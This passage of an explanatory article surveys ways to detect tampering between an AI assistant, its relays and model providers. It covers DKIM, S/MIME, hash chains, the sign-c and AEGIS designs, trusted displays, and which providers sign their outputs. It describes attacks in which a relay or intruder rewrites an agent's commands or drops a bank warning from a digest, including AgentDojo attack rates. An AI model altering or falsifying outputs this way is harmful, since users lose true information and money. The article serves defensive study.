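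A valid DKIM signature shows that a particular domain signed the message, but that may not be the domain the reader has in mind. A thief who registers a domain resembling Harrow Timber's can send email from it with a valid signature. DKIM doesn't require the signing domain to match the sender's address, so mail providers use another standard, DMARC, to compare them. DKIM is still useful for the rule that puts every message from the bank at the top of the digest, because the code can require a valid signature from the bank's real domain.

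With S/MIME, an older standard, the sender's mail program signs the message with a key tied to a certificate in the sender's name, and the recipient's program verifies the signature. Neither company's mail servers can then change the body unnoticed, although S/MIME usually leaves the subject line unsigned. Every sender needs a certificate, and a small supplier like Harrow Timber may well not have one.

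Both kinds of signature cover the original email, but the bookkeeper reads the assistant's digest, which the bank never signed. Suppose the digest says "Bank (signature verified): account details for Harrow Timber are up to date." The bank's signature may be valid, but on an email that says the opposite. An intruder who controls the assistant can also put "signature verified" beside an invented message, because the label is just text that the assistant writes.

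The signature helps only if a program outside the assistant checks it and shows the bookkeeper the signed text. An ordinary mail program can do this. The separate program that looks up the digest's quotations can too, if it also verifies the signature on each original it fetches. It would then catch a bank notice that someone had altered in the mailbox, even though the digest's quotation would match the altered copy.

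A signature also can't guarantee that a person and an assistant will read a file the same way. If someone signed the spreadsheet from Li's study, the signature would be valid both for the bookkeeper, who sees $1,000, and for the assistant, which receives 1,000,000. And if a thief deletes the bank's warning, there is no signature left to check.

### How numbering reveals a gap

Suppose the bank numbered its notices to each customer and signed the number along with the text. A program that found notices 41, 42 and 44 in the mailbox could detect that 43 was missing. The thief couldn't relabel 44 as 43 without making its signature invalid.

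Linking the notices with hashes makes the sequence harder to tamper with. Each notice carries a value cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, mₙ), where H is the hash function, cₙ₋₁ is the previous notice's value, and mₙ is the notice's own text.

| Notice | Value it carries | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | c₄₁ | The starting point, already checked |
| 42 | c₄₂ = H(c₄₁, m₄₂) | Matches |
| 43 | c₄₃ = H(c₄₂, m₄₃) | No such notice in the mailbox |
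| 44 | c₄₄ = H(c₄₃, m₄₄) | H(c₄₂, m₄₄) gives a different value, so something came between |

Substituting a harmless text for notice 43 would still leave the chain broken, because it is practically impossible to find another text that produces c₄₃. The link also lets the program check the whole series up to that point against one trusted value, such as c₄₄ if the bank displayed it on its website.

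The gap doesn't reveal what notice 43 said, so the bookkeeper would still have to phone the bank. More seriously, the chain can't show that the latest notice is missing. If the warning about Harrow Timber was number 44 and the bank has sent nothing since, the bookkeeper sees 41, 42 and 43 with no gap. Notice 45 would expose the gap, but it might arrive after the morning's payments. The bank could fix this by sending a signed notice of the latest number at a set time each day, and the bookkeeper would treat its absence as a warning.

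Ordinary email has no such numbering, so the bank would have to add it. The program would also have to check the mailbox or the assistant's full list of messages rather than the digest, which omits most messages by design.

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) applies the same idea to a model's answer, which often arrives in many small pieces. The hash of each piece includes its position, and the chain starts from a hash of the request. The last piece carries a signature over the chain's final value. A relay that drops or reorders pieces, or cuts the answer short, breaks the chain. If the relay deletes the bank's email from the request, the provider signs a hash of the shortened request, which doesn't match the hash of the request the assistant sent. Guan built a prototype and tested it locally, and states that the scheme doesn't prove an answer is true.

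### The sign-c scheme

Luo and colleagues showed that a relay can rewrite a coding agent's commands. They also designed a defence called sign-c, which needs a signing program at the model provider's end and a small checking program, or shim, beside the assistant. It requires no changes to the model or the assistant. The model's answer consists of the text x, which a person reads, and the command c, which the assistant executes.

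1. The signing program takes the tool calls from the answer, in order, with each call's identifier, name and arguments. It adds the field that records why the model stopped writing.
2. It puts these into a standard form, κ(c), which stays the same if a relay changes the spacing or the order of the fields.
3. It hashes κ(c) and the standard form of the request, κ(q).
4. It combines the two hashes with the session number s and the turn number t, giving b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩, and signs b. The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing an old answer.
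5. The shim recomputes b from what it sent and received. It passes the command to the assistant only if b matches and the signature is valid.

If the model outputs a command to save the payment to Harrow Timber as a draft and the relay changes it to "send", the hash of κ(c) changes. The relay has no private key to sign the new value, so the shim rejects the command. The shim also signs outgoing requests, and the provider's end verifies them the same way.

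The relay might remove the signature to make it look as if the provider never signs. To prevent this, the shim needs the provider's public key in advance, along with a rule that answers on this route must be signed. It can fetch both directly from the provider's website over an encrypted connection. Where the network allows connections only through the relay, the shim's installation package can include them, much as browsers come with a list of sites that they must contact only over encrypted connections. The shim then treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still block the answer, but the operator will notice the outage.

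This works only if whoever runs the relay doesn't control how the user gets the shim. A reseller who supplies the assistant, the relay and the shim together could also supply a false key.

In tests, the shim rejected all 353 tampered programming solutions and all 58 tampered fixes to Django. On AgentDojo's office and banking tasks, it cut the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of its users' tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack or defence. Any change to a signed field changes the hash, so the perfect rejection rate mainly shows that the software worked.

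False rejections are the more informative result, because a relay that harmlessly reformats answers could make the shim block honest ones. Luo and colleagues found no false rejections in 694 untampered AgentDojo responses, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. They tested only changes in spacing and field order on one relay program. They didn't test relays that reassemble an answer from pieces or convert it between providers' formats, although many people use relays for that conversion.

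The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer. The percentage is so small partly because the median answer took nearly 18 seconds. For a one-second answer, the overhead would be about 0.3%, which is still negligible.

### The unsigned text

Sign-c leaves the text x unsigned, which is a large gap for a bookkeeper who reads a digest. A relay can remove the warning about the account number without changing the command, and the signature will still be valid.

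A digest contains no commands, so its standard form is always an empty list of tool calls and a note that the model finished normally. The relay could therefore replace all five lines, and the shim would accept the new ones. The request may still have some protection on its way to the model, because the signature also covers it. But Luo and colleagues don't say which parts of a request the standard form keeps, so it isn't clear that removing the bank's email would cause a rejection.

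The assistant's developer may be able to get around this gap simply by having the model deliver the digest as a tool call, for example to a tool named "show digest" that takes the five lines as its arguments. The lines would then be part of c, and the signature would cover them. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, but they say that developers can extend the standard form for agents that execute code found in the text of an answer.

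The scheme can also encrypt the body of each message between the shim and the provider's end. It uses authenticated encryption, so decryption fails if anyone has changed the data. This should protect the text from tampering as well, provided the shim refuses unencrypted answers. However, Luo and colleagues present the encryption as a way to keep the relay from reading messages, and they list unsigned text among the scheme's limitations.

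### Why signing the whole answer is difficult

Signing the whole answer causes false alarms because honest relays change answers too. They reorder fields, add billing information or combine the pieces of an answer, and any of these changes invalidates a signature over the exact bytes. Luo and colleagues tried signing different amounts of the answer, and when the signature covered the text, the shim rejected every harmlessly reformatted response. An operator who sees constant false alarms will probably switch the check off.

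NanoGPT, a service that resells access to many models, describes the same problem in its documentation. One of its suppliers, RedPill, signs a receipt for each response that includes a hash of the exact bytes. Unless the answer is streamed, NanoGPT normally rebuilds it before passing it on, so the customer's copy no longer matches the receipt. Customers can ask for the original bytes on some models, but they then lose some of the benefits of using a reseller, because NanoGPT doesn't repair faulty tool calls, retry empty answers or switch to another supplier if RedPill fails.

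Guan's scheme signs whole answers after converting them to a standard form that ignores spacing, field order and different ways of writing the same number. The signature therefore stays valid if a relay changes the layout, but not if it changes the content. If a relay has a good reason to change the content, such as removing personal data, it signs a receipt that links the original answer to the new one. The customer decides which relays may do this.

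The receipt shows that a trusted relay made a change, but not that the change was reasonable. A relay on the customer's list could delete the bank's line from the digest, sign for the deletion and pass every check. Wu and colleagues write in their review of such schemes that the protection depends on what is signed and which signers the customer trusts.

### Attested relays

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a design that protects both the text and the commands and requires nothing from the model provider. It puts the part of the relay that handles messages into an enclave, an area of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The owner still runs the programs that manage logins, billing and the choice of provider account, but these programs never receive the messages.

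The user needs to know which program is running in the enclave. The relay's operator publishes the source code and records a hash of the finished program in a public log. The user, or someone the user trusts, reviews the code, builds the program from it and confirms that the hashes match. At the start of each session, the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, containing the hash of the program it is running, a fresh random number from the user and the identity of the connection. A small program on the user's computer checks the attestation before it sends anything.

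The order of these steps matters because some existing enclave services let the user verify a response only after it arrives, when the service has already received the user's messages. In AEGIS, if the check fails, the bookkeeper's mail never leaves the office.

The enclave then forwards every byte unchanged, and only to provider addresses built into the program. An answer counts as complete only when its end marker arrives, so the relay's owner can't cut off the last line of a digest and pass off the rest as complete. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary relay, including changes to commands and changes that started only after a trigger.

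AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay program added 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounts for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Larger requests had longer delays, with 52 milliseconds added for one megabyte and 183 for four. The bookkeeper would hardly notice even the longest delay compared with the time the model takes to respond.

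The user still has to trust several things:

- The enclave's hardware and its maker, which for the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have broken other enclave designs by exploiting flaws in processors.
- The review of the code, because a bad program can have a perfectly correct hash.
- The checking program on the user's own computer.
- The organisations that issue web certificates, because the enclave relies on them to recognise the model provider. A false certificate could send the messages to an impostor.
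- The model provider, the model and the assistant.

The review is manageable because the trusted part of the relay has only 851 lines of code. The researchers planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The researchers call this a pilot, and a hostile author would hide a fault more carefully than they did.

AEGIS also doesn't stop the relay's owner from seeing the size and timing of messages or refusing service, though neither would let the owner change the digest. AEGIS doesn't protect against a hostile email, and neither does a direct connection to the provider.

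### Trusted displays

A trusted display, which the attacker can't alter, is usually a separate device with its own confirmation button. Some banks issue card readers of this kind, and many cryptocurrency owners use hardware wallets. The computer sends the transaction to the device, which displays the data to be approved. When the person presses the button, the device produces a signature or code valid only for those data. If malware has changed the account number, the device displays the changed number.

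To check the payment to Harrow Timber, the bookkeeper needs the device to display only the amount and the account number. But the device will display the thief's account number if that is the one it receives, so the bookkeeper has to compare the number with an old invoice rather than the assistant's version, which may also contain the thief's number. Displaying only the saved payee's name would not reveal the change, because the thief kept the name "Harrow Timber" and replaced the account number saved under it.

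The person reading the data also has to understand them. Bybit's signers used hardware devices, and the devices signed the malicious transaction sent to them. A small screen can show a payment in plain words, but an instruction to replace the contract that governs a wallet may appear as a long string of letters and digits. People who can't interpret the screen tend to approve the transaction anyway.

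Long documents are even harder to check on a trusted display. Showing all 40 emails on the device would mean reading the inbox again on a worse screen. A hash of a long contract would let the partner and the bookkeeper confirm that they had the same file, but not check its terms. Trusted displays are therefore most useful for the last step before an irreversible action, when the person has only a few values to check. Even after reading a false digest at 07:00, the bookkeeper could still stop the theft by checking those values on the card reader.

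### Which guarantees each mechanism gives

| Mechanism | Who produced it | Not changed | Nothing missing | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM | The signing domain | The signed parts of an email, after the sending server | No | No |
| S/MIME | The certificate's holder | The body, between the two mail programs | No | No |
| Signed, linked notices | The organisation that numbers them | Yes | Yes, once a later notice arrives | No |
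| sign-c | The model provider, for commands | Commands | Commands within one answer | No |
| Signing the whole answer | The provider or other signer | The whole answer, apart from changes by trusted relays | Pieces within one answer | No |
| Attested relay | The provider, through its web certificate | Everything between the user's computer and the provider | Within one request and answer | No |
| Trusted display | No | The displayed data are what the person approves | No | No |

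The last column would stay the same even if a provider could prove how it computed an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide such a proof, which anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would show that the provider holds a record of a computation that produced the visible answer from the customer's request, using the model and hidden prompts the provider had committed to. It allows small deviations below published limits. The check would fail if the provider substituted a cheaper model or a relay edited the answer. But a model that has read the thief's email can run exactly as promised and still leave out the bank's warning.

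Signatures can still make a comparison of the digest with the messages more reliable, by showing that the messages are genuine.

### Who signs answers today

The largest model providers don't appear to sign the answers that people read. The blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote in March that no major lab offered signed outputs, and Luo and colleagues reported in May that providers attached no integrity tags that customers could verify. In *Feature request*, a customer on OpenAI's forum asked for a way to prove that a text had come from the company's models, and nobody who replied knew of one. A separate *Feature Request* asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign their answers so that relays can't alter them. Such a service may still exist, but a provider that offered one would have good reason to advertise it.

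When Claude reasons before answering, the reasoning comes with a field named "signature". The field lets Anthropic recognise Claude's reasoning later, but the bookkeeper can't use it to check the digest, and a relay could edit the visible text without changing the field. In August 2025, Anthropic described the field as a token that verifies that Claude generated the reasoning, which Anthropic checks when the customer sends the reasoning back. By July 2026, Anthropic's documentation called it an encrypted copy of the reasoning. A cryptographer who tested the field for the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* found no sign of an actual digital signature, and found that OpenAI's reasoning data work similarly.

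Some smaller services do provide signatures. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala and RedPill each run a gateway in secure hardware that signs a receipt for each exchange. The receipt shows what the gateway received and returned, but the customer needs separate evidence about the machine that ran the model.

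That evidence is patchy. According to NanoGPT's documentation from November 2026, when RedPill passes a request to a supplier called Tinfoil, RedPill's record contains no hardware evidence about Tinfoil. For another supplier, the record covers the gateway but not the machine running the model. Answers directly from Tinfoil or a third supplier, Chutes, are unsigned. In NanoGPT's tests, the receipts had also disappeared within a day, so anyone investigating a false digest a month later would need to have saved them.

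Explanations for why the large providers don't sign their answers are mostly guesswork, and neither of the two given here comes from a provider. meawoppl thinks signing would be easy but would hurt sales, because a customer could pass a signed answer to others who would otherwise have paid for their own. Someone replying on OpenAI's forum argues that a signing key would be hard to protect across thousands of servers, and the customer who had asked for signing answers that a separate, better-guarded signing service could hold the key.

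Signatures help only if someone checks them. Phala warns that ordinary programs connecting to its gateway don't verify the attestation or the receipts, and that customers need special software to do so. A bookkeeper whose assistant uses such a service should ask the developer which program checks them and whether the assistant stops when a check fails.
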